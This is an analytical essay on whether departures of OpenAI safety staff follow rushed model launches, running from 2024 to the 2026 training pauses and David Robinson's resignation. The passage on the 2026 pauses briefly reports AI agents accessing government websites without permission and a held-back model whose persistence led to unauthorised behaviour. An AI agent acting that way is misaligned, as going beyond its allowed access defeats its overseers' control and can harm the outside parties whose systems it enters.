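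But her spokesperson denied that rushed releases played any part and said she was leaving after "big wins". Departing executives often say such things, so the denial deserves little weight. She may also have had other reasons to leave. Some colleagues suspected that Altman considered her disloyal after the board crisis, and she was under strain from dealing with clashes between Brockman and some of her teams.

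Altman told staff that the three had decided to leave "independently and amicably", and that OpenAI had announced their exits together to make the handover smoother. If so, the company chose the announcement date for at least some of them. It could also have chosen the date of Sutskever's announcement in May.

### Whether departures cluster after rushed launches

Insiders described two launches in 2024 as rushed, GPT-4o in May and o1 in September. If rushed launches triggered departures, those two months should have more departures than the other ten.

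The rushed launches were in May and September. Counting Leike, Sutskever and the safety researchers in the table, at least one safety researcher left in May. None left in September, since Murati, McGrew and Zoph were not safety researchers. At least one left in five of the other ten months (February, April, August, October and November). Safety researchers therefore left in half the months with a rushed launch and half the months without one.

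Counting the three executives makes the case for a trigger look a little better, because both launch months then had departures. If launches made no difference and each month had a 50% chance of a departure, the chance of this would be

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Even if a rushed launch always led to a departure, the evidence would favour that explanation by only four to one. The evidence would be weaker if any of the other researchers on Goldman's list left in June or July. If people left in both months, the ordinary rate would be departures in seven months out of ten, and the ratio would drop to about two to one.

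The May 2024 departures stand out for their seniority, because OpenAI lost both leaders of a safety team on the same day. But Leike may have been reacting to Sutskever's exit, so the two resignations can't be counted as independent evidence about the launch.

The idea that a rushed launch alone triggers resignations is harder to reconcile with o1, because no safety staff resigned in the six weeks after its launch. Staff reportedly objected to o1 on safety grounds, and it was more worrying than GPT-4o for anyone thinking about future AI. But nearly half of the long-term safety staff had left by then, and they may have included the people most likely to resign over a rushed launch.

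Later launches show no clearer pattern. None of the departures in the table came in the month after GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.5, although outside testers had only about a week with each. The official in charge of catastrophic risk did step down at about the time of o3, but giving up a post is not the same as resigning in protest. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* also dates the news to the day OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework, so the move could be linked to either event.

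### The pauses of 2026 and Robinson's resignation

By autumn 2026, OpenAI was sometimes willing to put safety ahead of its schedule. That summer it had halted some training for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, and in August it said its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It then paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its AI agents had accessed government websites without permission.

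On 28 September, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

In 2026, OpenAI's managers gave up a launch the day before the company's own developer conference, where Altman was due to speak. With GPT-4o in 2024, by contrast, they had refused to move a launch that they had timed to beat Google's conference.

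OpenAI has since made it a formal requirement that models pass checks before they move from research to use by staff, and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A review requirement alone would not have changed much in May 2024, because the Preparedness Framework already called for one. The testers' problem was that nobody would move the launch date. The decision to move the date for GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore better evidence of change than the new rules.

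These events are evidence against the idea that OpenAI always puts products first, but they are little evidence of how it behaved two years earlier. The company was responding to embarrassing incidents, and other AI companies' leaders were also calling for a slowdown, so a delay would hurt it less. Helen Toner, the former board member, called the summer pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that there was no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would give themselves enough time in future.

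People kept leaving despite the pauses. Axios reported in August that Heidecke had recently left, along with three others who had worked on safety or ethics. In early October, David Robinson resigned and explained why in The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

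Robinson argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing models and then fixing the problems that appeared. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

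His complaint is the closest to Leike's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes him as saying that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

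If Robinson's dates are right, he joined OpenAI in about spring 2023 and was there when it launched GPT-4o. He stayed for more than two years after that launch and resigned over launches in general. Someone can therefore object strongly to the pace of releases without any single release making them leave. On the symptom reading, this was also true of Leike.

Robinson's exit also shows that dates can mislead. His essay appeared five days after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but he had probably decided to leave, and written most of the essay, before then. Judging by the dates alone, a reader would conclude that he left because of a launch that OpenAI had cancelled for safety reasons, which is the opposite of his complaint.

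The day before the essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny noted that TechCrunch's report of Robinson's resignation did not connect it to the dismissals. Without his essay, readers could easily have assumed that he was protesting against them.

### The people missing from the comparison

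Reporters are more likely to write about a safety researcher who leaves angrily, or just after a launch, than about one who leaves quietly at another time. The table therefore probably overstates how often departures follow launches and how often the people leaving criticise the company. Before OpenAI changed its exit agreements, they discouraged criticism and so had the opposite effect. It isn't clear which bias was stronger in spring 2024.

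There are also too few launches to show any but a very strong pattern. Insiders have described a rush in detail only for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. For the others, the number of days outside testers had is at best a rough guide to whether the launch was rushed, because testers may get a week when the company is in a hurry or when the model differs little from the last one.

The largest missing group is the people who stayed. About 16 of Kokotajlo's 30 were still at OpenAI in August 2024, after the same launch and broken promise of computing power. Some current employees told Kahn and colleagues that they were content, and hoped for fewer conflicts now that colleagues they considered too worried about safety were leaving. But those who stayed weren't necessarily content. Kokotajlo himself stayed for months after he began to think about leaving, and didn't resign until April 2024.
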